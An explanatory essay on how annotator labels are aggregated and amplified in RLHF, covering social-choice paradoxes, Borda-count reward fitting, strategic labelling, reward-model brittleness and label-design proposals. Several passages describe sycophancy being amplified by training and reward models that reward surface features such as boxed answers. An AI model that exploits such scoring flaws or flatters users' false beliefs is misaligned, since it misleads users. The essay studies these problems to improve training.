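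## What the reward model and further training make of the labels

An annotator can accept what a response states, regardless of who or what wrote it. The developer then combines her label with other people's, fits a reward model to them all and trains the policy on the reward model's scores. Users see what the trained policy writes, not her label, and each of these steps can lead the policy to state something that no annotator accepted.

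### Accepting p and accepting q, but not both

Suppose three annotators judge statements one at a time, and the developer records the majority verdict on each. Let p be "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" and q be "The Great Wall is visible from low Earth orbit".

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1** | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| **Annotator 2** | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
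| **Annotator 3** | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| **Majority** | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Each annotator is consistent, but the three majority verdicts contradict one another, so no annotator endorsed all three.

Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges. Suppose a court should find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and she breached it. A majority of the judges can find that the contract was valid, and a different majority that she breached it, yet most of the judges can vote against liability because each of them rejects one of the findings.

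*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule that treats all people alike and all statements alike can turn every combination of consistent individual judgements into collective judgements that are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.

A developer therefore has to give something up, and some options preserve a real person's view better than others. If one annotator's judgements settle everything, the result is her view. The developer could also accept a statement only if a large enough majority of annotators accepts it. List and Pettit report that with k statements, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. This works because fewer than one annotator in k rejects any given accepted statement, so even if the objectors are all different people, at least one annotator accepts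 the whole set. But three statements require a majority of more than two thirds, which nothing in the table gets, and ten require more than 90%.

A third option is to vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion. In the table, this gives "p and q", which is Annotator 1's view. It can also give a conclusion that everyone rejects. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two think the danger is serious, two think the device would work and two think they could bear the loss. But each worker rejects one of these premises and so opposes the purchase. Deducing the decision from the premises that most of them accept commits them to buying the device.

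The theorem covers judgements that people either make or don't, so it matters most if labels express endorsement rather than mere approval, which needn't be consistent in this way. A reward model that keeps the proportions also avoids the contradiction for a time, because the proportions of annotators who accept p (two thirds), q (two thirds) and both (one third) could all be correct probabilities.

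### Borda count

Fitting a reward model implicitly applies a voting rule to the labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when there is *hidden context*, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by *Borda count*, the average probability that annotators prefer a response to an alternative. Hidden context is anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which standard she had in mind. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from all the alternatives, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

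Borda count agrees with the majority when there are only two responses, so the fit for the Great Wall pair is unaffected, but the two may disagree when there are three responses. Suppose five annotators compare a flat correction ("No, it isn't"), a hedge ("Some people say it is, others disagree") and the myth. Three rank the correction first, the hedge second and the myth last. The other two dislike being corrected, so they rank the hedge first, the myth second and the correction last.

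| Answer | Preferred to the correction | Preferred to the hedge | Preferred to the myth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correction** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **Hedge** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| **Myth** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The correction beats each of the other answers head to head, but the hedge has the highest average. Fitting scores to these labels puts the hedge about 0.31 above the correction. The reward model then predicts that 58% of annotators would prefer the hedge to the correction, but 60% of them actually prefer the correction.

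If the developer had left the myth out, the correction would have scored higher. So including an answer that nobody ranks first can reverse the order of the other two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to pick the head-to-head winner among Borda count's known failures. It also points out that, unlike an election's fixed list of candidates, a language model's possible responses form a vast space, and that the model changes as developers collect data. So a response's place in the ranking may depend on which other responses the developer sampled.

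Borda count also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the reward model gives that information a low score, even though the few students who need it would gain far more than the others would lose. More data wouldn't help, because comparisons record what people prefer but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons, and add that giving the most weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

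In their experiment, the hidden context was the question the annotators answered. They trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness labels, on its harmlessness labels and on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to elicit a harmful response from a model. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7% and the combined model for 25.1%. Nobody had asked the annotators how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, so the combined model's trade-off came from pooling the labels.

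Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each response, since a wide range signals hidden context. In one version, ranking responses by the low end of their range reduced the jailbreak figure from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing accuracy on helpfulness. This method scores responses more conservatively where labels conflict, but it doesn't identify which annotators were right.

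### Labelling to influence the result

An annotator who understands how the labels combine may get a better result by misreporting her preferences. In the example with five annotators, suppose two of the three who favour the correction pretend to prefer the myth to the hedge. The hedge's average falls from 70% to 50%, while the correction stays at 60% and now comes first. Both annotators know that the myth is false and like it least, so their labels favouring it express neither endorsement nor approval, and would mislead anyone who took them as evidence about the wall.

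Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study such incentives mathematically. In one example, two annotators care about different qualities, which we can call warmth and precision. One response scores ½ on both, and another scores ¾ on warmth and 0 on precision. The first has the higher total, so a method that maximizes the total picks it. If the annotator who cares only about warmth pretends to dislike precision as much as she likes warmth, her reports cancel out the other annotator's, and the method picks the warmer response.

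They call a training method *strategyproof* if no annotator can ever gain by misreporting. The two existing methods they examine, both designed for annotators with diverse preferences, are not strategyproof. They show that a single strategic annotator can make the result of one of these methods almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. But with k annotators, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy, as measured by the annotators' average satisfaction. The proof relies on a classic result about voting, that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

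As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each annotator's preferences separately and taking the median weight for each quality. Exaggerating a preference then has little effect, because a median doesn't depend on how far out the extreme values are. Under their assumptions, which include linear preferences, annotators gain little by misreporting, and the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of annotators and labels grow.

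All of this work is theoretical, so it shows that annotators could gain by misreporting, not that they do. Annotators paid by the task may not care what the model eventually outputs, and they rarely know how others have voted. People who rate a public chatbot because they want it to favour their politics have a stronger motive to misreport.

### Scores for text nobody has read

Once fitted, the reward model scores responses that no annotator has seen, as it did throughout InstructGPT's final round of training. Although this resembles blind endorsement, an annotator who prefers one response to another makes no commitment about a third, and she can't know which other responses the reward model will treat as similar. By contrast, someone who says that everything Smith says is true knowingly commits herself to statements she hasn't heard, and others can hold her to them.

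The developer is a better candidate for accepting the statements that score highly, because it decides to rely on the scores. But in doing so it is only betting that the scores will mostly be good enough. If it finds that a false statement scored highly, it can fix the reward model without taking back anything it has said. The developer is responsible for its product's output, but that doesn't mean it accepted every statement to which the reward model gave a high score.

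Whether the bet is good depends on how well the reward model scores text that nobody has labelled. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the prompts and responses in a standard test of reward models in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing them, adding typos or putting quotation marks around them. In the test's maths problems, the correct solution always gave its final answer in a box and the wrong one gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%. A reward model that had learned to favour boxes would do well on the original test without checking any mathematics.

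Ordinary paraphrasing did less damage, reducing the accuracy of a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves by between 5 and 12 percentage points, depending on the kind of prompt. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores cut its losses from all the alterations on chat prompts from 15.3 points to 7.9, but lowered its accuracy on the unaltered ones by about 3 points. Some of the alterations were deliberately perverse, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct computer code. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues altered existing responses, and a policy in training may write text that differs more from anything the annotators saw.

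Reward models can also fail on unaltered text when the task is different. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports that one reward model's scores for correct and incorrect answers to GSM8K, a set of maths questions, overlapped substantially. The model scored a fair number of correct answers below incorrect answers to the same question. The paper's test set includes only pairs in which the correct answer scored at least 2 points higher, so it leaves out the model's clearest mistakes.

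*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes how training produces a policy whose responses are distributed differently from those the annotators compared. The reward model therefore has to extrapolate to styles, lengths and loopholes that were rare in the labelled data. The reward model can predict fresh labels accurately and still fail systematically on some kinds of prompt.

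Developers can look for such failures. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a method that uses the reward model's own scores to guide text generation towards responses it scores wrongly, then adds these responses to its training data. This made the model more robust without harming its results on ordinary tests. But its scores then depend less directly on the annotators' judgments, since no person compared some of the examples it learns from.

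### From 70% to 99.98%

The policy changes the labels' effect again. If β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, the policy with the highest average score after that penalty is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, r is the score, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response therefore becomes more probable the higher it scores, and a smaller β makes the effect stronger. (Shapira and colleagues use the same formula but write β for the inverse of the penalty weight.)

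In the Great Wall pair, A leads B by ln(0.7/0.3). If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the odds of A against B in the trained policy are

(0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the odds are 7 to 3 and the policy gives A 70% of the time, the same rate at which the annotators chose it. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the odds to about 4,784 to 1, so the policy gives A 99.98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result for both RLHF and direct preference optimisation, and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

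| Annotators who chose A | Policy gives A, β = 1 | Policy gives A, β = 0.1 | Policy gives A, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88.2% | Over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | Over 99.99% |
| 95% | 95% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

At the values of β that developers use, a user can't tell a contested answer from one that almost every annotator preferred. If she asked the question ten times, a policy with β = 1 would have only a 3% chance of giving A every time, so she would probably notice that the answers varied. With β = 0.1, the chance is 99.8%.

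The discursive dilemma returns in the same way. Suppose the developer uses the labels of the three annotators in the first table to train a policy to answer yes or no to whether p is true, whether q is true and whether both are true. When β is 0.1, training turns a two-to-one split into odds of 1,024 to 1. The policy then says yes to p, yes to q and no to "p and q", each about 99.9% of the time. The original proportions could all have been correct probabilities, but the policy's can't be, because if p and q are each 99.9% probable, "p and q" must be at least 99.8% probable, not about 0.1%.

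According to Shapira and colleagues, training hardly increases sycophancy when the starting model is confident in the true answer whatever the user believes. But it has to be very confident. Even if it gives the true answer 99% of the time, the 70/30 labels still produce a policy that gives the myth 98% of the time when β is 0.1. They also show that under strong optimisation, a few agreeable responses with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. Errors in the scores of unusual text are therefore especially dangerous at this stage.

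These figures describe the best possible policy under the formula, and real training only approximates it. Other methods also amplify majorities. A developer can leave the policy alone, sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score. If A and B are equally likely, 16 samples will include at least one A 99.998% of the time, and the developer will keep A whenever it appears. The size of the majority makes no difference, since A only needs to score higher than B. Training without any penalty has the same tendency, because the best policy then always gives the highest-scoring response, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains.

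### When amplification helps

Amplification can be useful. If annotators are mostly right and their errors are random, turning a 70% majority for a true answer into 99.98% removes nearly all the errors, much as taking a majority does in Condorcet's calculation. Slocum and colleagues accept that some overweighting of the majority can help for this reason, and note that researchers attribute much of the disagreement in Anthropic's data to noise.

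But the formula amplifies a shared error or a slight difference in taste just as strongly. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with direct preference optimisation for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept using the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. Presumably no annotator thought that nearly all fictional doctors should have the same name.

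They propose splitting the penalty into two terms, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the policy close to the starting model. If variety has the right weight and two answers start out equally likely, the policy would give each as often as annotators preferred it. In their experiments, a setting between this and ordinary training worked best. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) also aims to match the annotators' proportions, but only for prompts without a single correct answer. The restriction is sensible because matching the labels on the Great Wall question would mean repeating the myth 70% of the time, which is better than 99.98% but still not what a developer should want. The right amount of amplification depends on whether the split reflects noise, taste or a shared mistake, which can't be determined from the labels alone.

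Shapira and colleagues suggest a different repair for prompts in which the user states a false belief. They subtract from the score of any agreeing response the smallest amount that stops training from making agreement more common. If a user says he believes the wall is visible from the Moon and the labels again split 70 to 30, that amount is 0.85, which is A's entire lead. The policy goes back to giving each answer half the time, so the labels for this pair have no effect. The repair requires the developer to know which beliefs are false, so on these prompts the developer's judgement overrides the annotators'.

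### The label as an instruction

By the end of training, the labels work as instructions about what to say. The statement "70 of 100 annotators preferred A" is an accurate record if 70 of them did, but it doesn't establish whether A is true or what anyone should tell a user who asks. Training uses this record to make the policy more likely to produce A, whatever led the annotators to choose it.

The instruction also depends on which answer the majority chose, but hardly at all on the size of that majority. With β = 0.1, if 40 of the 70 annotators who chose A had chosen B instead, the policy would have given B 99.98% of the time. If 20 more had chosen A, the policy's answers would barely have changed. This resembles a vote on a motion, where the winning side gets its way whatever its margin. The strategic annotators described earlier use their labels as votes, to control what the model says.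 Other annotators influence the model too, but may think they are only giving an opinion.

How much the change matters depends on what the labels were for. Under Coyne's extension model, annotators apply the designers' policy, so an instruction about what to say is roughly what the designers wanted from them. If the designers wanted evidence of public opinion, a model that nearly always states the majority view misrepresents that opinion. An authoritative panel may well intend its labels as an instruction, but a panel that split 70 to 30 might have preferred the model to mention both views.

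Each annotator chose between two responses, and none decided that the model should state A almost every time. The developer chose the starting model, the prompts and the weight of the penalty. With the same labels and a penalty weight of 1, the policy would have given the true answer 30% of the time.

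## Collecting labels whose meaning is known

If annotators give only a single label for "the better response", a policy trained on those labels can learn to state a falsehood, whether the annotators believed it or only liked how it sounded. Coyne's main recommendation is that developers split annotation into separate dimensions, such as accuracy and tone, each with its own annotators, instructions, checks and method of combining the answers. He considers even familiar categories such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness too broad, since helpfulness alone covers correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

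Who should label a dimension depends on the standard behind its question. Factual questions call for annotators who know the subject, and questions about a community's opinion call for a sample of its members or people who know it well. When reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, the designers must decide for themselves or hand the decision to a representative panel. Coyne's reasons for keeping the decision are that a company has a stake in how its product talks and that it stays clearly responsible for any harm. Democratic legitimacy is a reason to hand it to a panel, especially when the decision affects many people.

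One topic can need more than one kind of label. Coyne gives the example of whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that who won is a matter of fact, but he would let a representative panel decide whether the model should answer. An annotator who only picks the better of an answer and a refusal gives one label for both questions.

### Factual claims

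For factual claims, the developer should break each response into statements and ask whether each is true, false or impossible to tell. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did something close to this at Google DeepMind, asking 475 people recruited online to judge 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models, with access to the web. Individual judgements matched carefully made reference labels 75.1% of the time, and majority verdicts matched them 80.6% of the time. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every sentence, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. People evidently tended to go wrong on the same sentences, so hiring more of them would help less than giving them better evidence.

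How the developer supplies the evidence also matters. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and showed people different parts of its output on the sentences it was least sure about. People who saw its verdicts, explanations and confidence relied on it too much. Those who saw only search results and quotations did better when the checker was right and no worse when it was wrong, although this benefit disappeared as they gained practice. For the Great Wall question, a developer should therefore show annotators NASA's page rather than a note saying the myth is false.

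"Cannot tell" has to count as a valid answer. Jain and colleagues offered the option "Can't confidently assess", but asked people to avoid it and scored it as an error. That may be reasonable in a test of accuracy. In training data, it would encourage people to guess, and their guesses could not be distinguished from judgements.

To choose competent annotators, the developer can mix in true and false statements that it has already checked. Some of the false ones should be popular myths, which can mislead even people who do well on other questions.

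### Taste, tone and contested values

To learn which tone annotators prefer, the developer should show them two responses that state the same facts in different tones, ask each annotator which one they would rather receive, and allow "no preference". Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing each annotator's labels instead of an average, so that reward models can represent different tastes and researchers can study ties.

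Averages can be misleading even when the annotators are experts, because experts can also disagree about contested questions. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.087 for experts' ratings of how responses handled boundaries. This means that differences between the responses accounted for roughly 9% or less of the variation in the ratings, and most of the rest came from the experts. An average of such ratings may not match any expert's judgement. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a developer would most like to defer to them.

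For contested values, the developer should state whom the annotators represent and keep the whole distribution of their answers. The Community Alignment dataset has answers from at least ten people for 2,582 of its prompts, but ten is still a small sample. If 70% of a population holds a view, about 30% of random samples of ten will include either at most five people who hold it or at least nine. The responses that annotators compare also have to express different values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the dataset, found that models' ordinary responses to a prompt are too similar to reveal how annotators' values differ, so the researchers generated more varied ones.

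### The Great Wall form

Here is a three-part form for the Great Wall comparison, with invented results for the same 100 annotators who split 70 to 30.

| Part | What the annotator sees | Question | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facts, from memory** | "The Great Wall is visible to the naked eye from the Moon." | True, false or cannot tell? | 50 true, 32 false, 18 cannot tell |
| **Facts, with a source** | The same statement and NASA's page | True, false or cannot tell? | 4 true, 93 false, 3 cannot tell |
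| **Tone** | Two answers saying that the wall is not visible, one warm and one plain | Which would you rather receive, or have you no preference? | 76 warm, 14 plain, 10 no preference |

The 50 who answer "true" from memory are the 40 believers and 10 unlucky fact-checkers from the mixed group described earlier. The 20 who chose A for its prose doubt the claim or have no view.

The old result now separates into two findings. Half the annotators believed the myth, and nearly all of them gave it up when they saw a source. About three quarters prefer a warm answer to a plain one. Together, these findings favour a warm answer that says the wall isn't visible, which neither A nor B gave. Neither finding is a reason to train the policy towards A. Fitting Bradley–Terry to the tone labels, without the ten annotators who had no preference, gives warmth a lead of ln(76/14) ≈ 1.69. This lead applies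 only when both answers are true. Half of users probably believe the myth, judging by the answers from memory, so the model should also explain where it comes from.

The developer would use different people for different parts, because a good fact-checker may not share the tastes of ordinary users. This question doesn't involve a contested value. But if a parent had mentioned the myth in a bedtime story and asked the model to continue the story, the developer would also have to ask whether the model should correct her, and specify whose opinion it was collecting.

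### Rewards that a program can check

Where a question has a known answer, a program can replace annotators by comparing each response with an answer key. The reward then indicates that the response matches the key, not that anyone endorsed or approved of it, and it tracks the truth only as well as the key and the matching rule allow. If the key contains the correct answer, "no", the 70 believers couldn't lead the policy to answer that the wall is visible. But if whoever wrote the key believed the myth, the program would reward A every time, and there would be no dissenting labels like the other 30 to suggest that something might be wrong.

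Matching rules also produce errors. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that a program may reject "180 minutes" because the answer key has "3 hours".

Developers can also turn such checks into preference data. Lambert describes pairing a correct solution to a maths problem, as the preferred response, with an incorrect one. In a similar example with two poems about a goldfish, the preferred poem is the one written so that every sentence starts with "g", even if a reader would have liked the other better. A dataset can therefore contain labels in the usual format that record nobody's preference, and anyone interpreting it should find out which labels came from people.

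### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric is a list of written criteria for a good response, usually with weights, which a person or a language model checks one at a time. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the reward as

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

where each c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is that criterion's weight. A reward from an answer key is the case with a single criterion. They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

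These weights could still favour the myth. Suppose a rubric for the Great Wall question has one essential criterion, that the answer says the wall isn't visible, and two important ones, a friendly tone and flowing prose. Response A meets only the two important criteria and scores 1.4/2.4 ≈ 0.58. Response B meets only the essential one and scores 1.0/2.4 ≈ 0.42. Unlike the fitted lead of 0.85, the criterion scores show the developer why A won.

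A rubric reward shows that a judge found certain criteria met, and the choice of criteria expresses the views of whoever wrote them. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics from reference answers. A policy trained with these rubrics scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Training with rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, and training with rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers gave 32.0%. Training on a model's overall ratings, without a rubric or a reference answer, gave 23.9%. The study did not compare rubrics with human preference labels. Its best method overall was to show the judge the whole rubric and have it give a single score, which again hides how the criteria were weighted.

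Some rubrics are themselves learned from preference labels. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both for predicting recorded preferences. On the Great Wall pair, it would reward any criterion that favoured A, such as confidence. *C2* (2026) warns that most methods assume their rubrics are correct, and trains its judge to reject misleading ones. But *C2* also learns only from preferences, so it might treat a rubric that correctly favoured B as misleading.

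Wang and colleagues used a language model to turn written comments from more than 7,000 human annotators into yes-or-no judgements on principles such as clarity or accuracy, and trained a reward model on these judgements. They compared it with a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences between the same responses. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) similarly compares checklists that a language model wrote for each instruction with Skywork, a leading public reward model.

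| Test | Reward model fitted to preferences | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench: picking the better response (Wang and colleagues) | 68.9% | 76.3% |
| Arena Hard v2: the trained policy's score (Wang and colleagues) | 47.5% | 55.6% |
| FollowBench: meeting every constraint (*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*) | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| AlpacaEval: wins against another model (*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*) | 44.8% | 36.2% |
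| RewardBench: predicting preferences about safety (*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*) | 93.0% | 71.4% |

Separate criteria did better in the first three rows, but the comparison in the first row favours them because Wang and colleagues chose a principle to suit each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the score on JudgeBench fell to 70.9%, only two points above the preference model. On a separate test, their model was better at recognising clarity (90.6% to 84.4%) but slightly worse at recognising accuracy (89.4% to 91.5%), though the gap in accuracy could be due to chance.

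Their filtering may also have discarded useful labels about accuracy. They kept a principle only if all the other annotators had commented on something similar. This removes eccentric opinions, but it could also remove the comment of the one annotator who noticed a factual error. Requiring such agreement is sensible for judgements of clarity, but a claim that someone has checked against a source shouldn't need it.

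### AI feedback under written principles

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write principles that a language model uses to compare responses. Coyne finds two of his roles in this method. The choice of principles extends the designers' judgement, because the principles are specific enough to contain some of their preferences. When the model applies a principle, it supplies evidence from its training data about what the words mean and how people use them. Coyne thinks mixing these roles is often incoherent when people do the annotating, but it seems less troubling here because the designers contribute before the model does.

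When a model labels responses using written principles, the meaning of its labels depends on who wrote the principles. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group chooses them, so the model applies that group's judgement to new cases. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a model extracts them from annotators' existing labels, so whatever was unclear about those labels remains unclear. A vague principle such as "Choose the more helpful response" also leaves the model, like the annotators before it, to decide whether a friendly falsehood is helpful.

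If language models can't take responsibility for a claim and don't like or dislike anything, their labels express neither endorsement nor approval. The labels can still track the truth, and a developer can measure how well. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for majority verdicts. On the 280 sentences where its repeated verdicts agreed least, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people saw the evidence the checker had found.

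*TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed with one another on almost 80% of preference judgements, while language models agreed with one another on more than 90%. Agreement between models is weaker support for a label, however, because models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

Agreement with people isn't always the right standard either. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) calls AI feedback biased whenever its preferences depart from human ones. By that definition, a model that always chose the true answer about the Great Wall would be biased, because 70% of the annotators chose the false one. The definition suits questions of taste, but for questions of fact the developer should compare the model's labels with known answers.

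### Recombining the scores

Training usually needs a single reward, so the developer has to combine the separate scores. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, show why a score for truth isn't enough. Their automated checker split long responses into claims and searched the web for evidence about each. They trained a small model on different combinations of scores, and had another language model compare the small model's responses from before and after training.

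| Reward | Claims supported by evidence | Responses preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Truth | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Truth and amount of detail | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Truth and relevance | 68.1% | 54.4% |

Without a score for relevance, the model could earn a high reward by stating truths that nobody had asked for. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and then gave a long account of immigration law.

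The gains may be fragile. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this method and four others. With a tenth of the original training, Chen and colleagues' method raised the share of supported claims in biographies only from 35.8% to 36.9%. When they trained the same model with each of the five methods, none significantly improved the model, apart from two results on long responses. They also found irrelevant but supported claims in 36% of the biographies that Chen and colleagues' method produced. Such a reward shows that a search found support for a response's claims, but not that the response answers the question.

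The weights also set a price on truth. In the last row of the table, the reward for a response in the correct format is

F/(T + 1) + 0.1 × W

where T is the number of claims, F is the number that the evidence supports, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the response to a reference response and 0 otherwise. A response with nine supported claims that loses the comparison earns 9/10 = 0.9. A response with eight supported claims and one unsupported claim that wins it earns 8/10 + 0.1, which is also 0.9. In a response of this length, winning the comparison is worth one unsupported claim.

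No experiment can establish that this weighting is right. Coyne points out that any single reward contains such a weighting, including a reward fitted to ordinary preference labels, where nobody chose one. He suggests asking whether the designers should set the weighting, whether it calls for evidence, or whether a representative panel should decide.

A developer could reject any response that contains a false statement and use tone only to choose among the rest. That works well for the Great Wall question, but it would also reject a long, useful answer for one wrong date. A compromise is to reject responses only for errors that would mislead the user about what she asked.

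Claims that nobody can check need a score as well. Amatya and colleagues describe KnowRL, a method that gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, which is more than 1 only if p is above two thirds. To maximize this reward, a model should decline whenever it is less sure than that. The published KnowRL model declined most of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. The right threshold depends on the question, since users may welcome a guess with a 60% chance of being right about a film's release date but not about a medication dose.

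### What separate labels cost

Jain and colleagues' annotators worked through about 25 sentences an hour. At that speed, one person would need 48 minutes to check two ten-sentence responses, and having five people check both would take four hours of work in total. Chen and colleagues didn't use human checks because of the cost, citing an estimate of $4 for a person to check the facts in one long response. Specialists cost more. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, a doctor working at the same speed would charge $80 to check the two responses.

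Even ordinary preference data is expensive. Lambert says a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks, and that developers must book mathematics and coding annotators weeks ahead. Automated judging saves on wages but takes a lot of computing. Grading pairs of responses to 130,000 instructions against checklists took about four days on eight high-end processors.

A developer who can't afford the full form for every pair can use it on a random sample. At 50 cents a label, 10,000 ordinary comparisons cost $5,000. Checking the facts in both responses for 500 of those pairs, at $4 a response, would add about $4,000. The developer could then estimate how often annotators preferred a response with a false statement to one without any, and how much of that preference remained once the facts were the same.
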